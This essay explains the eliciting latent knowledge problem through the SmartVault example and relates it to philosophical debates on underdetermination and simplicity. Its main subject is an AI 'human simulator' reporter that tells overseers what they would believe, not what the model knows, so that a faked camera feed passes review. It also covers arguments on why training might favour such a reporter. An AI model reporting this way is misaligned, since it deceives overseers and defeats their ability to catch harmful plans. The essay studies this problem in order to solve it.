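# Empirically equivalent theories and whether simplicity favors an honest AI reporter

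## Two reporters that give the same answers in training

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including things that the people asking cannot see for themselves. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem and its standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group. A similar problem arises in the philosophy of science, where two theories can fit the same evidence and still disagree about what the world is like. Philosophers have argued for over a century about whether there is more reason to believe the simpler one.

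### The SmartVault

The example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. It has so many sensors and actuators that no person could operate it well, so an AI system does. The core of the system is a *predictor*, a trained model that takes in the current camera view and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People judge which forecast videos look good. The system learns to predict those judgments and then searches for actions whose forecasts score well.

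But two videos could look identical even if one sequence of actions left the diamond safe on its pedestal and the other left it in a robber's pack, with a fake picture in front of the lens. The predictor has to predict the second video correctly too, which it can hardly do unless something in its computation tracks the robber and the fake. In that sense it knows that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge, but one sign they use is a feature of the computation that correlates robustly with the fact, where the correlation helps explain why the model predicts well. That seems clear enough for this example.

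To ask questions about what is happening in a scene, people attach a *reporter* to the predictor. The reporter is an additional piece of network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers in ordinary language. Training it requires answers they can trust, so they choose scenes simple enough for a careful viewer to understand completely, in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope that a reporter that answers correctly in these scenes will also answer correctly in scenes that nobody can follow.

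Two quite different reporters would get perfect scores in this training. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people each use a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The human net has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "inside a robber's pack". An *honest reporter* finds the diamond among the predictor's points and works out which human category that location falls under. It translates what the predictor represents as true into human terms, filling in the human net with what people should believe. The 2021 report calls it the direct translator. A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the videos from the predictor, fills in the human net with what a person would believe after seeing them, and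 answers from that.

Here is how the two answer the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

| Situation | Predictor represents | People conclude | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in and the camera works | Diamond there | Diamond there | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in full view | Diamond gone | Diamond gone | No | No |
| A robber tapes a photograph over the lens, edges showing, and takes the diamond | Diamond gone | Diamond gone | No | No |
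| A robber feeds the camera a flawless false picture and takes the diamond | Diamond gone | Diamond there | No | Yes |
| A fault in the lens makes a full pedestal look empty | Diamond there | Diamond gone | Yes | No |

The first three rows can go into the training data because people label them correctly, and both reporters give the same answers on them. The fourth row is the dangerous one, because if a human simulator is used to vet the vault's plans, a plan that ends in a perfect fake will pass. The last row is less harmful, but it shows that the simulator reproduces people's errors in either direction.

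The fourth row can't be added to the training data because feedback can depend only on what the people giving it observe. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI that learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, training doesn't determine whether the AI learns to predict correctness or the engineer's verdict. These predictions differ when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prefer the name "evaluation simulator" for an AI that predicts the verdict, since the judge need not be a person. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies the distinction to large language models.

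The name "human simulator" can mislead in another way. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, an online post (ELK is the usual abbreviation for the problem), points out that such a reporter reasons for itself, roughly as a person would, instead of looking up the answer in the predictor. It need not aim to please anyone. Other reporters could reason in less human ways and still get every training question right. The honest reporter therefore has many rivals, and the human simulator is only the easiest one to picture.

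### Agreement so far and agreement on everything

Philosophers speak of *underdetermination* when the evidence does not settle which of several theories is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. We know they did not buy six oranges, but we would need more evidence, such as a look in the bag, to tell whether they bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples.

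Theories are *empirically equivalent* when they imply the same observations, which can mean either the observations made so far or all possible observations. If two theories agree only on the observations made so far, a later experiment may distinguish them, and the philosopher Lawrence Sklar called this kind of underdetermination transient. No experiment can distinguish theories that agree on all possible observations. The textbook example comes from Newton's physics, in which a universe at rest looks the same from inside as one drifting at constant speed.

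Wolf and Read (2025), in *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology*, discuss an intermediate case, in which theories make different predictions but the differences can be made so small that no measurement will ever tell the theories apart. Two of their models of dark energy, the unknown component that drives the universe's accelerating expansion, can match each other on the quantities cosmologists measure today. In the far future, the universe collapses in one model, while in the other its expansion only stops accelerating. Wolf and Read call this permanent underdetermination, which is a little confusing because the encyclopedia uses "permanently" for agreement on all possible evidence.

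What counts as observable also changes over time. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that any judgment that two theories are empirically equivalent holds only relative to the instruments and background knowledge of its time. Friedl and colleagues use the planet Neptune to make a similar point about AI. Astronomers inferred its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but none of them found it with a telescope until Johann Galle did in September 1846.

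The two reporters are equivalent only on the training data. *Off-distribution*, on inputs unlike those seen in training, they give opposite answers, which people can read but can't check. This is odd by the standards of physics. Rival Newtonian theories differ about something hidden and agree on everything an instrument could show, whereas these reporters openly disagree, "yes" or "no", about an ordinary diamond. The visible disagreement helps less than one might expect, because in practice people have only one reporter. When it answers "yes", they can't tell whether it is honest, since an honest reporter would also answer "yes" if the diamond were safe.

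People can improve their view, as Galle did, but only up to a point. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the viewers check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notice nothing. A reporter that imitates these viewers gets the question wrong and is penalized. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough viewer, one who checks all hundred, gets it right, and it will still fail when the AI exploits some fact about transistors that no human knows. Better labels therefore rule out one simulator but not a better-informed one. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued something similar about the history of science. New evidence does break ties between theories, but there is usually another well-supported rival,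 often one that nobody has thought of yet.

### Priors, and the odds between two hypotheses that fit

Training ends with some reporter, so if the data don't determine which one, something else does. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that this holds for machine learning in general. Any number of classifiers fit a given dataset perfectly but behave differently on new cases, so a learning method needs an inductive bias. The bias may be a restriction, which rules out some candidates from the start, or a preference, which ranks the rest.

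*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example of a learner with no initial preference among functions. The learner is trying to identify a function from the numbers 0 to 18 to those same numbers, and has seen 4 go to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. If the arithmetic wraps around at 19, the rules *x* and *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) both fit, but for an input of 0 the first gives 0 and the second gives 9. Altogether 19<sup>16</sup> functions fit the three observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible outputs at 0. A learner that starts by giving every function the same weight therefore knows no more about the output at 0 after the observations than it did before.

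Those starting weights, which a person gives to hypotheses before seeing the data, are a *prior*. In training, the prior is whatever makes the process favor one solution among those that fit the data equally well. It could be the shape of the network, the algorithm that adjusts the network's parameters, or a penalty an engineer adds on purpose.

Bayes's rule gives the arithmetic. Write *H* for the honest reporter, *S* for the human simulator and *D* for the training answers. In the form that *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) uses, the odds after seeing the data are

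$$\frac{P(H \mid D)}{P(S \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H)}{P(D \mid S)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(S)}.$$

The first ratio on the right, the Bayes factor, measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than the other. Both reporters reproduce every training answer, so it equals 1, and the odds after training are just the prior odds. More data of the same kind changes nothing: a million videos of blatant theft leave the ratio at 1, as ten do. (When a hypothesis has adjustable parameters, the Bayes factor tends to count against the more flexible one even if both can fit the data. A fully specified reporter has nothing left to adjust.)

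A *simplicity prior* gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. The *description length* of a hypothesis is the number of bits needed to specify it in a given language, and Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives each hypothesis the weight 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, where *K* is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. Put such weights into the rule above, with *L* for length, and with equal fit it becomes

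$$\frac{P(H \mid D)}{P(S \mid D)} = 2^{\,L(S) - L(H)}.$$

If the two reporters differ in length by 10 bits, barely more than one typed character, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favor of the shorter one. At 100 bits the odds pass 10<sup>30</sup> to 1. Under a prior this steep, almost any difference in length is decisive, so the honest reporter is favored only if it is shorter, which depends on the predictor.

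Predictable labeling mistakes can favor a human simulator over an honest reporter. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes a method that adds the bits needed to describe a model to the bits needed to describe the data given that model. Suppose people label a million yes-or-no questions and get a few wrong in a predictable way. An honest reporter disagrees with those labels, so a description of the data that relies on it has to list them as exceptions, at about 20 bits each. A human simulator reproduces the mistakes, so it needs no such list. Ten mistakes would cancel a 200-bit advantage for the honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues nevertheless think the inductive bias is more likely to be the fundamental obstacle. Even with flawless labels, both reporters would fit the training data equally well, and a bias that did favor the honest reporter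 would withstand a small amount of error.

The claim that simplicity favors honesty has no definite content until someone fixes the language in which descriptions are measured. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some code, namely one that gives short names to the hypotheses the prior favors. For the claim to hold in practice, training must also prefer what is short in the chosen language, and whether it does is a question about gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks) rather than logic.

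### Truthful and honest

Choosing an honest reporter differs from choosing a true scientific theory, because an honest answer can be false. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it states what the answerer believes. Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen for offside calls. The linesmen are right 99% of the time, and when they are wrong, the referee who repeats their call is honest but wrong. Another referee falsely believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, and he overrules a correct report. He is also honest but wrong, although he had the information he needed.

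The predictor in the vault can be wrong in both of these ways. If a robber fools the predictor along with everybody else, the honest reporter answers "yes" even though the diamond has been stolen, and it has still done its job. A human simulator can be right by luck, as when the predictor mistakenly represents a theft and people look at the screen and see a diamond that really is there. A reporter is honest if its answers match what the predictor represents. To be useful here, simplicity has to lead to a faithful translation of what the predictor represents, whether or not the predictor is right about the diamond.

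This affects how much of the philosophical debate applies to AI training. Philosophers ask whether simplicity is *truth-conducive*, meaning that simpler theories are more likely to be true. A good argument that it is would not show that gradient descent finds the honest reporter. Even if simplicity is not truth-conducive, engineers may still be able to favor the honest reporter, because they have some control over the prior in training. They can penalize features other than length, provided they can find one that human simulators have and honest reporters lack.

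Still, the older cases are useful because people have studied them for so long. They include absolute rest in Newton's mechanics, successive theories of light, curves through data points, the invented color word "grue", and human choices that several sets of goals would explain. In each of them, rivals fit the same evidence. For any such pair, we need to know whether the rivals agree only on the observations made so far or on all possible ones. We also need to know whether the true rival is the simpler one, and in which language. If it isn't, or if nobody can tell, something else would have to break the tie, and that tiebreaker is useful for the vault only if it has a counterpart in the training of a reporter.

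## The SmartVault: which reporter has the shorter description?

The honest reporter initially seems to have the shorter description. To answer as a person would, a human simulator has to contain the person's concepts, how they depend on one another, and a procedure for getting from a video to a belief about the diamond. An honest reporter can leave that reasoning to the predictor and needs only a dictionary of where to find each human concept in the predictor's computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing complexity, hoping that training would produce the honest reporter.

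Engineers could widen the gap by training a separate reporter for each kind of question, or even for a single question. An honest reporter that only reports whether the diamond is in the vault needs entries for just a few concepts. A human simulator still needs nearly as long a description as before, because a person working out where the diamond is may draw on anything they know about cameras, robbers or tape.

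In practice, engineers would use rough substitutes for an exact bit count, such as stopping training early or penalizing large parameters. Christiano and colleagues don't choose among these because they think the same counterexample defeats essentially all of them.

### When the dictionary is longer than the human model

The length of the human simulator depends on the human model, and a more elaborate predictor doesn't change it. The length of the dictionary depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from human ones, and that distance has no obvious upper limit. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents solid bodies, the dictionary has to specify which bodies are people. If it represents molecules, the dictionary must also specify which collections of molecules are bodies. The predictor could instead represent atoms, or the fields underlying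 them, and each further layer plausibly makes the dictionary longer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the human simulator takes 10,500 bits and the dictionary takes 2,000 bits for each layer of abstraction between the predictor's concepts and human ones.

| Layers of abstraction | Honest reporter | Human simulator | Shorter reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 bits | 10,500 bits | Honest, by 8,500 |
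| 3 | 6,000 bits | 10,500 bits | Honest, by 4,500 |
| 5 | 10,000 bits | 10,500 bits | Honest, by 500 |
| 6 | 12,000 bits | 10,500 bits | Simulator, by 1,500 |

If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, being 1,500 bits longer puts the odds against the honest reporter at more than 10<sup>451</sup> to 1. Limiting the reporter to one question delays the crossover but doesn't prevent it. If this limit cut the dictionary to 200 bits per layer, the honest reporter would stay shorter through 52 layers and become longer at 53.

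Christiano and colleagues also give a more precise example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to three short rules. The predictor represents single cells. People in this world see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 area, and they explain the totals with objects. One kind of object sits still, another moves diagonally, and two that collide turn into something that grows and shrinks at random. To answer questions about an object, the honest reporter has to store the pattern of cells that makes it up, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator only has to store how the objects behave, which also takes more bits for larger objects but grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the honest reporter can therefore be longer than the human simulator. This assumes that the patterns have no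 short description of their own, since a large pattern that repeats a small one would take far fewer bits. The example also shows that the honest reporter can be long even when the predictor is very simple.

An AI has an *ontology mismatch* with people when it models the world with concepts that don't correspond to human ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* gives a small example. Scientists watch two sensors on the grid and notice that the second often fires 100 steps after the first. They suppose that an object travels between the sensors and call it a glider, without knowing that it is a pattern of five live cells.

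That entry in the dictionary would be short. Other mismatches could be much worse. Christiano and colleagues imagine a tower of physical layers, though they don't think it's very likely, and an AI that predicts society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. They worry most about messy mismatches, where much of the AI's computation doesn't correspond to anything a person would recognize as a concept. A dictionary for such a predictor might have few general rules and many special cases.

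The counterexample shows only that a simplicity penalty could plausibly fail. That is enough for Christiano and colleagues to reject it, because they want a training method that works however the predictor turns out. They concede that the physical example isn't realistic and couldn't go on forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. They don't estimate how many layers a real predictor would have, and for many actual systems the honest reporter may well be shorter. But the dictionary could get longer as systems become more capable. Engineers might see a simplicity penalty work on a series of weak predictors and get no warning when it stopped working, because by then they couldn't check the answers.

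### A pointer to the people already in the predictor

In that argument, the human simulator has to include its own model of a person, but the AI may already have one. Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) considers an AI that people train both to make money and to answer questions, such as why Alice wired $1,000 to an account. If making money already requires the AI to predict people, it can reuse the same machinery to predict how a person would answer. But answering honestly may require new machinery to put its own representations into words. The vault's predictor is in a similar position, since it would be hard to forecast a burglary without some model of burglars.

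The human simulator is then little more than a pointer, an instruction to look up what a person who saw this video would say. If the pointer takes 500 bits, another invented number, the honest reporter with a single layer of abstraction is now 1,500 bits longer than the simulator, instead of 8,500 bits shorter.

The dictionary argument requires a predictor whose concepts are far from human ones, but that predictor doesn't have to model people at all. The pointer argument works even if most of the predictor's concepts are close to ours, as long as it models people well. Christiano and colleagues set aside the pointer argument and concentrate on the dictionary argument. They point out that even if engineers stopped the reporter from reusing the predictor's knowledge of people, the reporter could still model people on its own, and that could still be simpler than honest translation.

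Evan Hubinger, who worked on the problem with Christiano, compared the costs more carefully in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). He imagines two AIs with the same world model *W* and the same procedure *D* for deducing things from it. They differ only in a final function that turns the deductions into an answer. The honest function, *f*<sup>+</sup>, translates the question into the AI's internal language, finds the answer there and translates it back. The imitating function, *f*<sup>−</sup>, searches for a deduction of the form "the person gives answer *a* to question *q*" and outputs *a*. With *C* for length in bits, the total for each AI is

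$$C(W) + C(D) + C(f \mid W),$$

where the bar means that *W* is already available when we describe *f*. The first two terms are the same for both AIs, so only the last one matters.

Without the help of *W*, the imitating function should be much shorter than the honest one. It can feed the question to the modeled person as a string of characters, without any information about what the words mean, while the honest function needs a complete map between the internal language and English. But *W* is available, and a world model that includes people should already include a lot of information about English, which the honest function can reuse. Hubinger thinks it very plausible that this reuse saves the honest function all its extra bits. That would only make the two functions equally long, so something else would still have to favor honesty.

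He describes two cases in which the honest function doesn't get them back. In one, *W* represents people neuron by neuron. It may predict their words perfectly, but there is no easy way to read a word's meaning off neural activity. In the other, *W* has a higher-level model of how people get from words to conclusions, including their biases. The simplest way to write the honest function is then to copy this model along with its mistakes, which produces another imitator. The second case seems harder to dismiss, because real people make mistakes, and an accurate model has to reproduce them. An honest reporter would need extra bits to separate what people mean from what they get wrong.

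### Making honest translation pay for itself

Christiano proposed a way to even out the description lengths in cases like these. He noticed that an AI that translates honestly contains some information twice, because its translation and its model of people both have to specify how language works. If we describe the translation first, and then require the modeled people to use language in the same way, we should need fewer bits to describe the people. The bits saved would offset the bits needed to describe the translation.

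The saving depends on what fraction of the candidate models use the language correctly. If one in 1,024 does, then knowing that the right model is among them saves 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2<sup>10</sup>. The fraction would be far smaller for a whole natural language, so the saving would be far larger.

To shorten the description in this way, Christiano's method gives the AI two outputs, one honest and one that imitates people, and specifies its parameters in two stages. The first stage sets the parameters for both outputs and part of the world model, but not those that describe how people answer questions. The second stage sets the remaining parameters and rejects any candidate whose two outputs disagree on the training questions.

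In Christiano's own illustration, the world model takes *N* bits, where *N* is a trillion, the honest output takes 10,000 and the imitating output 1,000. An ordinary simplicity prior compares *N* + 10,000 with *N* + 1,000, and the imitator comes out ahead. Under the two-stage method, the first stage specifies half of the world model and both outputs, for *N*/2 + 11,000 bits. If a random candidate has only a 2<sup>−10,000</sup> chance of making the outputs agree, the second stage costs *N*/2 − 10,000. Together that is

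$$\left(\tfrac{N}{2} + 11{,}000\right) + \left(\tfrac{N}{2} - 10{,}000\right) = N + 1{,}000,$$

the same as for the imitator alone. This is about the best the method can do, since Christiano doesn't expect it to recover more bits than the honest output cost in the first place. It does worse if random world models tend to contain people who use language correctly, because agreement is then less of a surprise and saves less.

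To break the tie, Christiano suggested adding questions that people get wrong when they answer quickly but right when they take great care, perhaps with help from other AI systems. An AI that imitates the quick answers would fail these questions. An AI could still pass by imitating the careful answers, but it would have to model a more complicated procedure, for which Christiano allows 2,000 bits instead of 1,000. The honest AI's description would then be about 1,000 bits shorter, on assumptions he considered rather optimistic.

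### Attacks on the proposal

Hubinger tested the proposal by defending the honest AI and then looking for a dishonest one with a shorter description. He noticed that human simulators can also use the method's reduction in description length. The method allows any condition on the second stage, adding the bits needed to state the condition and subtracting the bits it saves.

The first difficulty is getting the right parameters into each stage, which Hubinger calls the bit-splitting problem. The proposal needs the translation in the first stage and the people in the second. But Christiano measured simplicity by the squares of the parameter changes, which favors spreading every change over both stages. The penalty for a change of 1 is 1 if a single stage makes it, but only (½)<sup>2</sup> + (½)<sup>2</sup> = ½ if each stage makes half. If the penalty used absolute sizes instead of squares, it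 would be 1 in both cases. It isn't clear which penalty describes real networks better. Hubinger suggests a network that can grow to any size, with a penalty proportional to its size, and he thinks that shouldn't be too hard to build.

Hubinger's composition attack makes the discount favor a human simulator over the honest AI. The simulator can leave its entire world model to the second stage and require only that the model be free of contradictions. This condition is short to state and saves many bits because it rules out so many candidates. The honest AI can impose the same condition and also require its two outputs to agree, but the two savings may overlap. Suppose that agreement alone would save 10,000 bits, and that 4,000 of them (an invented figure) concern facts about language that any consistent world model already settles. Agreement then saves only 6,000 more bits, and the honest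 AI ends up 4,000 bits behind. Hubinger sketches a repair with several rounds, in which imposing consistency first also shortens the description of the translation. He hadn't fully worked it out, and he warned that it could be extremely difficult to carry out in real training.

A more damaging attack exploits the training data. Since the method checks its condition on the training inputs, a human simulator can include a short instruction requiring the second stage to predict one part of each training input from the rest. A world model that satisfies this instruction must be accurate about nearly everything, including how people talk, so agreement between the outputs then barely shortens the description. Hubinger calls this dataset conditioning and considers it probably fatal to the original proposal.

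It also has the most promising repair, which is to check the condition on all possible inputs. The attacker then needs a test for which inputs are realistic, and such a test may take about as many bits as the world model itself. But if some of the training data carry a cryptographic signature, checking for the signature is a short test that picks out real data. To prevent this, engineers would have to keep the training data away from the part of the system that searches for violations, which Hubinger fears might make the method impossible to implement.

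The repaired version has a problem called "rocks for brains". Even a sensible person will answer some questions wrong because they are too hard, so the condition needs an exemption. The outputs must agree unless the modeled person couldn't understand the question. The easiest way to satisfy this is to model a person who understands nothing, as if they had rocks for brains. The exemption then applies to every question, and a condition that is so easy to satisfy saves no bits. Such a person could never have produced the training answers, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the size of the discount depends on how hard the condition is to meet before the data come in.

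Hubinger thinks this cancels the repaired version's gains. A fix would have to define the exemption without mentioning the modeled person, for instance by requiring agreement on all questions about basic facts. He doesn't think defining "basic" would be that hard, but he doesn't give a definition. So as of 2021, dataset conditioning defeated one version and rocks for brains defeated the other. In a milder attack on the repaired version, the modeled people never do anything complicated, such as choosing to live for a million years, which leaves less behavior to describe. Hubinger found a repair for this attack that gives the honest AI a factor of two, which may not be enough.

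Christiano didn't think the proposal had succeeded either, though he remained fairly optimistic that some approach could. A later version, in the report by Christiano and colleagues, applies the idea to the dictionary. Suppose a predictor represents the world as quarks. Instead of writing out which arrangements of quarks are diamonds, we could describe a family of possible definitions and choose the one that fits a few familiar facts, such as that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly, and occur in the earth's mantle. A few facts might be enough, and everything else people know about diamonds would then serve as a check. I think this is the most attractive version because it could shorten the dictionary no matter how many layers there are.

 

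The family must exclude the human simulator, which fits all the familiar facts equally well, and Christiano and colleagues don't know whether a suitable family exists. They also doubt that accounting for the people inside the predictor would be enough to favor the honest reporter. A human simulator accounts for how those people answer questions just as well as an honest translation does, and in fewer bits, so the honest reporter would have to make up the difference in accounting for the rest of the predictor.

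### Labels that people get wrong

All of these comparisons assume that people label every training question correctly. Each predictable mistake in a million labels adds about 20 bits to the honest reporter's description, as before, and nothing to the human simulator's.

With the invented numbers for the dictionary, 225 such mistakes would erase the honest reporter's 4,500-bit lead at three layers of abstraction. At six layers the honest reporter is already behind, and each mistake widens the gap.

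Collecting more data of the same quality makes this worse, because the honest reporter's lead stays fixed while the labeling mistakes accumulate. If people get one label in 10,000 predictably wrong, the mistakes cancel the 4,500-bit lead after a little over two million labels.

Free-text answers cause trouble even when they are all true, because there are usually many correct ways to word an answer, and a reporter that models the person can predict which one they will choose. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest comparing two answers and penalizing one only if it is clearly worse than the other, rather than training the reporter to match human answers exactly. An honest answer would then be penalized only when people were confident and wrong.

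Other AI systems could point out how a label might be wrong, and engineers could recheck or discard the few examples that push the reporter hardest toward imitation. Some mistakes are harmless. For example, if a chair is hidden behind a table and the predictor doesn't represent it either, an honest reporter will leave it out of the count, as the people did.

It would also help if the reporter could learn from less data. A reporter that needs only 10,000 examples can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000, because the training set will then probably contain no errors. But Christiano and colleagues expect the hardest cases to be those where the honest reporter is long compared with the predictor, and a long reporter may take a lot of data to learn.

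## Newton's mechanics and rivals that predict the same motions

Newton thought that space would exist even with nothing in it, and that every body is either at rest in this absolute space or moving through it. Acuña's *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence* describes Newton's most famous argument, which involves a spinning bucket of water. The water climbs the sides as it turns, so its acceleration has a visible effect, and Newton thought it made sense only as acceleration through space itself. Steady motion in a straight line has no such effect. Galileo had already observed that people below deck on a smoothly sailing ship can't tell that it is moving. DiSalle notes that Newton knew nobody can observe motion through absolute space, and Newton worked with motions relative to visible things such as the Earth's surface and the fixed stars.

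In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen built a family of rival theories from Newton's mechanics. Each theory combines Newton's laws of motion and gravitation with the claim that the solar system's center of gravity moves through absolute space at a constant velocity *v*. There is one theory for every value of *v*, and Newton chose zero. Any two of the theories contradict each other, but they all predict the same observable motions.

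### Why no mechanical experiment reveals the velocity

Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be the position of body *i* in absolute space and *m<sub>i</sub>* its mass. Under gravity, the body moves according to

$$m_i \frac{d^2 x_i}{dt^2} = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{G\, m_i m_j\, (x_j - x_i)}{|x_j - x_i|^3},$$

where *G* is a constant and the sum runs over all the other bodies. Now suppose that everything has an extra velocity *v*, so that at time *t* each body is at *x<sub>i</sub>* + *vt* instead. The separation between any two bodies stays the same, because *vt* cancels when we subtract one position from the other. The right-hand side contains only masses and separations, so the forces stay the same too. On the left, every velocity changes by *v*, but *v* is constant and drops out when we take the rate of change. If the original motions obey the law, so do the shifted ones.

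Astronomers measure quantities such as the distance between two planets or the time between two eclipses, which depend only on the separations between bodies. The Earth moves at about 30 kilometers per second relative to the Sun, and in the opposite direction six months later. If the Sun is at rest, the Earth's velocity along that line goes from 30 to −30. If the whole solar system is drifting along the line at 100 kilometers per second, the Earth's velocity goes from 130 to 70. The velocity changes by 60 in both cases, and gravity is needed only to explain that change.

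The same proof works for any force that depends only on bodies' relative positions and motions, so springs and pendulums can't distinguish these theories either. The theories therefore agree on all possible observations, as long as Newton's mechanics covers everything anyone could observe.

A simplicity prior doesn't seem to give a reason to believe Newton's choice, that the solar system is at rest. Setting its velocity to zero makes the calculations easier, and a zero is shorter than three numbers giving a speed in each direction. But "the solar system is at rest" is no simpler than "Sirius is at rest", and the two can't both be true, since Sirius and the solar system are moving relative to each other.

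### Doing without absolute rest

*Scientific realism* is the view that we have good reason to think successful theories are approximately true, including what they claim about things nobody can observe. Van Fraassen's example is meant to challenge this view, because a realist has to hold that one theory in the family is true but can't have any evidence about which one.

Kyle Stanford, summarizing his reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says realists can drop the claim about *v* and believe the rest of the theory. Most of what they believed would still be right even if one particular member of the family were true. Acuña calls *v* superfluous because no observable prediction depends on it, and takes this as a strong sign that it represents nothing physical.

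Removing absolute space from Newton's mechanics takes some work, because Newton used it to make sense of acceleration, which has observable effects. In the early twentieth century, physicists and mathematicians worked out a solution called neo-Newtonian space-time. It has distances between simultaneous events, but there is no fact about whether something happening today is in the same place as something that happened yesterday. Absolute velocity therefore has no meaning, but acceleration still does. For example, a speeding-up train is at rest in one unaccelerated frame of reference at the start of a period and in a different one at the end. Its average acceleration is the velocity of the second frame relative to the first, divided by the time that has passed. If that relative velocity is 30 meters per second and ten seconds have passed, the acceleration is 3 meters per second squared, whatever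 velocity anyone assigns to the first frame.

In this case, simplicity settles the dispute by removing the thing in dispute. That works well for physics, but not for the SmartVault. People who ask whether the diamond is still there won't be satisfied with an account that leaves the diamond out. The predictor probably can't leave it out either, because a stolen diamond may later turn up in front of another camera.

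### One theory in two wordings

A broader version of this reply treats the rivals as the same theory. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, starts from what it takes to prove that two theories have the same observable consequences. Nobody can go through the consequences one at a time. A proof short enough for a journal article has to work with the theories' own concepts and show that those of one theory do the same job as those of the other, which is likely to be possible only if the theories are very similar. If one of them contains something extra, the other makes all the same predictions without it, so the extra part is probably idle. Norton concludes that whenever we can prove two theories equivalent, we should take seriously the possibility that they are one theory in two wordings. His examples include wave mechanics and matrix mechanics, two early forms of quantum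 theory that physicists learned to translate into each other. (For a structural realist, who believes only what theories get right about relations, empirically equivalent theories don't differ in any way that matters, according to *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*.)

Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, agree that this is sometimes the right reply, and they find it in Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity. Einstein considered a magnet and a wire moving relative to each other. In the physics of the time, a moving magnet created an electric field, which drove a current through the wire. If the wire moved instead, there was no electric field, and a different kind of force drove the current. A meter would show the same current in both cases. They suggest Galileo would have said that there is a fact about which object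 is really moving, even if nobody can discover it. Einstein concluded that both descriptions referred to the same situation.

But the reply can go wrong. Suppose that one theory is standard particle physics and another adds an undetectable dragon in somebody's garage. If we treated the dragon as mere words and someone later invented a dragon detector, we would have been mistaken. Absolute velocity could also return to physics, since David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics requires it. Frost-Arnold and Magnus think there is no rule for such cases, but they suggest treating a difference as real if we have reason to expect that future instruments will detect it, or if taking it seriously helps scientists develop the theory. Before anyone could detect neutrinos, physicists reasonably expected that better technology would eventually make it possible, whereas a more powerful microscope would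 not help anyone detect absolute velocity.

The honest reporter and the human simulator can't be the same reporter described in two ways, because one answers "yes" to some questions where the other answers "no". Norton's reason for expecting a hidden similarity doesn't apply to them either. He infers the similarity from a proof that the rival theories agree. The reporters agree in training because the training scenes were chosen to be ones people could label correctly, so their agreement doesn't show whether they work alike.

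### Evidence from outside the theory

In *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991), Laudan and Leplin hold that any judgment of empirical equivalence is relative to the knowledge of its time, and they apply this to van Fraassen's family of theories. A theory usually predicts very little without auxiliary assumptions, such as an account of how a telescope works. Scientists add and abandon these assumptions, so a theory's observable consequences change. Laudan and Leplin imagine a new particle, the "bason", that absolute motion produces. If the solar system were moving through absolute space, physicists could measure its velocity, *v*, by counting basons.

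Someone could make the two theories empirically equivalent again. If no basons appear, perhaps they appear only above some threshold, and *v* is below it. If they do appear, a believer in absolute rest can claim that motion produces antibasons, which destroy basons, so we see basons because we are not moving. Laudan and Leplin admit that such changes always work when the new effect depends on something mechanical. They object only that the rate of basons is then a brute fact under the theory of rest, while the theory of motion explains it by *v*. This advantage looks small to me, since the value of *v* is inferred from the same count. It would be larger if a single value of *v* explained two results, such as the rates at two times of year when the Earth was moving through absolute space at 130 and at 70 kilometers per second.

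Their main conclusion still holds, because it is modest. We think *v* is undetectable because of Newton's mechanics, which could be wrong, so whether the theories are equivalent is itself a scientific question. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways the problem could remain. We can compare whole systems of belief, including their auxiliary assumptions, or we can accept that particular equivalences don't last and argue that a theory needs only some equivalent rival at any given time, even if the rival changes.

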